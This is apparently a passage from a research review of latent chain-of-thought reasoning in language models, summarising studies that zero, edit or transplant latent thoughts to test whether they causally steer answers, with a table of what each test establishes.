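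Jin and colleagues also trained each latent thought to predict the first token of the category that the replaced written step had reached. This raised the final share of edits that the model followed from 10% to 30% without reducing accuracy, but the share was still far below that for written reasoning. A model can therefore be accurate, and even depend strongly on its latent steps, without following the intended path.

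### Thoughts that steer the answer

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one of six latent thoughts to zero and lets the model recompute the rest. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several Coconut and CODI models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle thoughts often had the largest effect. Some of these changes may come from the use of zeros rather than from lost content, but that alone wouldn't explain why the effect varies so much between steps and tasks.

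The same study measured how zeroing one step changed the answer the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the influence passed from one step to the next, but in latent reasoning it often skipped steps. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early thought to the last one. A budget sweep that removes only the last thought could therefore also cut off the effect of earlier ones.

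Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers, while removing all but the first changed 8.7%. A small edit to an early thought changed 24.1% of answers when it moved the thought in the direction that most increased the correct answer's probability, without changing the thought's length. On average, this edit multiplied that probability by about 2.8.

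These edits show that early thoughts can steer the answer, but not that they normally do, because the researchers chose each edit to have the largest effect. Transplanting a whole sequence of thoughts from another question is a fairer test of their ordinary content, and it changed only 2.5% of answers. The transplants moved the model towards the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases, which Chang and colleagues see as evidence that they transferred a plan. But if every shift counts as either towards or away from that answer, about half of random shifts would also be towards it.

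A stronger test is to predict which answer should appear after the intervention. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does this for written reasoning. Replacing the hidden states of a written step in Qwen3-4B produced the exact predicted answer in 78.3% of 851 interventions, compared with 8.9% to 12.5% for replacements at random positions. For latent steps, the state swaps in looped models that follow chains of facts come closest to this standard, because the models often continued from the inserted entity.

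### What each test can establish

| Test and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops with fewer steps than in training | The trained model needs roughly its usual number of steps | Whether computation is missing, the output layer can't read the state, or any suitable filler would do |
| Accuracy drops with more steps than in training | Extra steps damage the state or make it unreadable | Whether the earlier steps did any reasoning |
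| Accuracy stays flat down to zero steps | The model can do the task without the steps | Whether it uses them when they are present |
| A model trained with a loss at every loop still fails with few loops | Missing computation is the more likely cause | Whether a model trained only on its final loop works the same way |
| A retrained output layer restores accuracy with few steps | The state already held useful information | Whether the new output layer did some of the reasoning |
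| Zeros in place of thoughts cause a collapse | The model can't handle zeros in those positions | Whether the original content mattered |
| Average thoughts or noise of the usual length lower accuracy | Content specific to the question helps | What that content is, and whether the filler itself misled the model |
| A model trained with pause tokens does worse | Training can make latent content useful for the task | Whether a particular trained model needs it |
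| States from another run produce the predicted new answer | The inserted states carry information that determines the answer | Whether the model has another route to the answer |
| A small targeted edit changes the answer | The thoughts can steer the answer | Whether they normally do |
| The answer follows an edit to the question | The model responds to the relevant facts | Whether it processes those facts in its latent steps |
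| A readable pattern is missing from matched controls | The pattern depends on the design or training of the latent steps | Whether the pattern affects the answer |
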